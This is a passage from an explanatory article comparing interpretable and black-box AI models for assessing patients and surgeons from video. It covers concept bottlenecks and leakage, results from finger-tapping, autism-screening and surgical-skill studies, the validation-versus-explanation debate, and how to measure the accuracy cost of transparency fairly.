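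In the second row, the clinician has noticed that the patient was carrying a bag and sets the arm swing to 0, which lowers the score to 1.4 and removes the flag. Clinicians can't correct a mistake this way with a heatmap.

The third row shows *leakage*, where information other than the named concepts reaches the final step through the concept values. Suppose most of the training patients with Parkinson's walked along a hospital corridor. If the developers trained both steps together, the network could improve its predictions by rating the same arm swing 0.9 in the corridor and 0.7 in a gymnasium. Both ratings look like a reasonable "yes", but the patient is flagged or not because of the background.

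Leakage can also make the loss of accuracy from transparency look smaller than it is, because a leaking model may match a black box by using information outside its concepts. The developers could reduce leakage by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the final step. The walk would then score 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 in either place. However, rounding also discards real differences of degree. PainChek's facial score resembles a rounded bottleneck, since it adds up nine facial movements, each scored yes or no.

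*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) compared a concept bottleneck model with a network that offered no explanation, using the same five-fold split of data to grade pain from the faces of sheep. The bottleneck model chose between three grades using only eight concept values. Its agreement with the correct grades, measured by kappa, was 0.524, compared with 0.609 for the other network. The bottleneck probably lowered accuracy, but the scores varied enough between folds that the size of the loss is uncertain.

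The study also found that the overall concept accuracy of 80.1 per cent was a misleading measure of what the model had learned. When two common facial states dominate the data, a model can score well without recognising the rare ones that indicate pain. The study recommends reporting how often the model detects each concept.

### Comparisons on the same videos

Three studies of human behaviour from 2025 and 2026 tested more and less transparent approaches on the same videos. Their accuracy was:

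| Task | More transparent | Less transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring finger tapping, 485 videos | Logistic regression on named features: 54.3% | Random forest on the same features: 56.0% |
| Identifying autism, 43 videos | Weighted sum of listed behaviours: 86.0% | Language model's verdict on the same lists: 81.4% |
| Identifying autism, 99 videos | Random forest on 30 named behaviours: 76.8% | AI model's direct verdict: 71.7% |

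The finger-tapping study gives the clearest evidence about simple models. Patients with Parkinson's tap thumb and index finger together as widely and quickly as they can for ten seconds, and a clinician scores the movement from 0 to 4. In *Interpretable and Granular Video-Based Quantification of Motor Characteristics*, Zarrat Ehsan, Tangermann and colleagues (2025) computed about a dozen features, such as how far the fingers opened and how often the tapping stopped. They tested the models on each of the 74 patients after training them on the others.

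The 95 per cent intervals mostly overlap, at about 47 to 61 per cent for logistic regression and 49 to 63 per cent for the random forest. Logistic regression came within one point of the clinician's score slightly more often (95.7 per cent compared with 94.1 per cent).

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of model. When the researchers measured the angle between the fingers instead of the distance, accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent for logistic regression and 51.3 per cent for the random forest. The distance features also did better than three earlier methods on the same videos, the best of which reached 47.5 per cent with 116 features. One of those methods was a deep network, but the researchers had to rebuild it from its published description. It also used measurements of the tracked hand as input, so the comparison doesn't show whether raw pixels could have improved accuracy.

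Uncertain labels may have hidden differences between the models, making many look about equally good even if some measured the patients' movements better. A new assessor rescored 27 videos on which the software's score had differed from the original clinician's by more than one point. The new score matched the software's nine times and the clinician's five times, and fell between the two the other 13 times.

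The 43-video study used a vision-language model to list what preschool children did while playing at home. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, then applied a fixed formula to the list. Each behaviour's weight depends on how much more common it is in autistic children than in others:

weight = ln(sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

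A clear repetitive movement has a weight of 1.84, which corresponds to a behaviour about six times as common in autistic children. The formula reduces the weight of uncertain behaviours, caps the total for social behaviours, and flags a child whose overall total is at least 1.5.

On average, the formula found about two more of the 12 autistic children than the language model did from the same lists, with the same specificity. However, the researchers had chosen the cut-offs using these children. When they chose the cut-offs again without the child they were testing, the results implied an accuracy of roughly 82 to 86 per cent, so the formula's advantage could be very small.

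When the vision-language model judged the videos directly, it flagged 86.1 per cent of autistic children and 37.6 per cent of the others. The formula could match those rates with a lower cut-off, so judging the videos directly was no better at telling the groups apart. But the system missed three autistic children in every run because their lists of behaviours were nearly empty, and a different formula could not have used the missing behaviours.

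In *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (2026), Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 30 behaviours as clinicians would. A random forest using those scores correctly classified five more of the 99 test children than Gemini did when it classified them directly. The comparison gives the forest an advantage, because the researchers trained it on diagnoses but trained Gemini only to score behaviours.

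The random forest is also hard to follow, even though its inputs have names. Two logistic regressions that a clinician could follow had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the forest. But they used only ten and five behaviours and came from earlier studies, so the gap may not be due to their simplicity. Honarmand and colleagues write that all four classifiers beat the direct verdict on F1, but one of the logistic regressions scored 0.67, below the direct verdict's 0.69.

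None of the three studies compared an interpretable model with a network trained to make the same judgement from pixels. The Norwegian cerebral palsy study comes closer, but its networks used skeletons instead of pixels. They raised far fewer false alarms than the earlier model, whose hand-picked features probably missed something useful. The evidence so far suggests that a simple model often loses little accuracy once good features are available, but that finding them can be difficult.

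### Teaching a model where to look

Developers can also use human explanations to train a model. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) tests this on SAIS, a system that rates a surgeon's stitching as low or high skill from video of robotic prostate surgery.

Two trained raters marked the parts of the video that justified a low rating. The researchers then added a module called TWIX, which learned to predict the marked frames while SAIS learned to rate skill. In outline, training reduced the sum of two errors:

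training error = error in rating skill + error in identifying the marked frames

At the hospital that had supplied the training videos, the AUC for rating how surgeons pushed the needle through tissue rose from 0.821 to 0.843. Bias between groups of surgeons also fell. Before TWIX was added, SAIS's "low skill" ratings were right about 85 per cent of the time for novices but only 75 per cent for experts. Kiyasseh and colleagues report that TWIX raised the figure for experts by 20 per cent in one passage and 32 per cent in another. The smaller increase is more plausible, because the larger would bring 75 per cent to 99 per cent. When they grouped surgeons by the size or cancer severity of the prostates they operated on, the gains for the worse-off group were 19 and 20 per cent.

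The benefits did not carry over fully to other hospitals. At a German hospital, the 19 per cent gain shrank to 1 per cent. In some tests outside the original hospital, both the worst-off group's results and overall accuracy declined.

Still, at the original hospital, training SAIS to provide explanations both improved accuracy and reduced bias, contrary to the assumed trade-off. SAIS remained a black box that highlighted frames, so this result doesn't show that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes. The raters' marks also gave it extra information, which may have caused the improvement whether or not anyone saw the highlights. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, from the same group, examines whether those highlights are reliable and equally good for all surgeons.

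### Validation instead of explanation

Some critics think that carefully verifying a model's accuracy matters more than explaining its decisions. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, arguing that doctors often use effective treatments without knowing how they work. General anaesthesia is one example. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues note that doctors used it for many years without knowing exactly how it causes unconsciousness, though they understood its risks and benefits.

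*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to help clinicians judge individual decisions. It recommends thorough validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct route to safe systems. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, similarly warn that explanations of a black box produce "ersatz understanding", because the opaque model still makes the decision.

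Rudin agrees with much of this criticism because it is mainly about post-hoc explanations. However, London would accept a well-tested black box if it were more accurate than an interpretable model, while Rudin doubts that developers often have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

SenseToKnow's false alarms among Black children support the case for validation, because only a comparison of groups revealed them. The pneumonia model supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because tests on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the asthma pattern. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk.

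The comparison with medical treatments also has limits. An anaesthetic is chemically the same in every hospital, but a video system may be used with new cameras, rooms and patients. The software can also change, and Honarmand and colleagues point out that Google could update the model behind their system without telling its users. Earlier validation might no longer apply after an update, and an interpretable model would make it easier to judge what had changed.

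In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or harder for clinicians and software to make good decisions together. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations are a safeguard against losing control of AI systems, and that validation alone can't provide this safeguard. But an explanation works as a safeguard only if it is faithful to the model, and developers have to test that too.

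### Measuring the cost fairly

Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such a report would be useful only if the comparison were fair. Developers should use the same patients and the same training and test sets for both models, with all of one person's videos in the same set. They should also put similar effort into tuning both models, and design the features without looking at the test patients' data.

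Suppose a network and a formula assess the same 200 patients:

| | Formula right | Formula wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 154 | 16 |
| Network wrong | 10 | 20 |

The network is right about 170 patients (85 per cent) and the formula about 164 (82 per cent). The difference of 3 percentage points comes entirely from the 26 patients on whom only one of them was right. Its standard error is:

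√(16 + 10 − (16 − 10)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.025

The 95 per cent interval for the difference therefore runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the data are compatible with no loss of accuracy from using the formula, but also with a loss of 8 points. The clinic should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, and then check whether the whole interval lies below that limit. To narrow the interval to 2 points on either side, the developers would need about 1,250 patients if the models disagreed as often as they did in this sample.

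The average loss can also be small when the loss for a small group is large. If a fifth of the patients used walking frames and the whole loss fell on them, the formula would be 15 points less accurate for that group. The developers should report the difference and its interval for each group that matters, and collect enough patients to make those intervals narrow enough to be useful.

Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recommend testing models at other institutions and checking whether their predicted probabilities are accurate. They suggest including at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise check. They report that deeper networks tend to predict better but give less reliable probabilities. A network could therefore give more correct answers than a formula while misleading clinicians about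 how certain those answers are.

The comparison should also include clinicians, randomly assigned to use one model or the other, because their decisions affect patients. Suppose those using the network were right 86 per cent of the time, and those using the formula were right 88 per cent of the time because they could spot badly measured steps. The formula would then be the better choice, despite being 3 points less accurate on its own. The stroke and X-ray experiments give little reason to assume such a benefit, so the developers would have to measure it.
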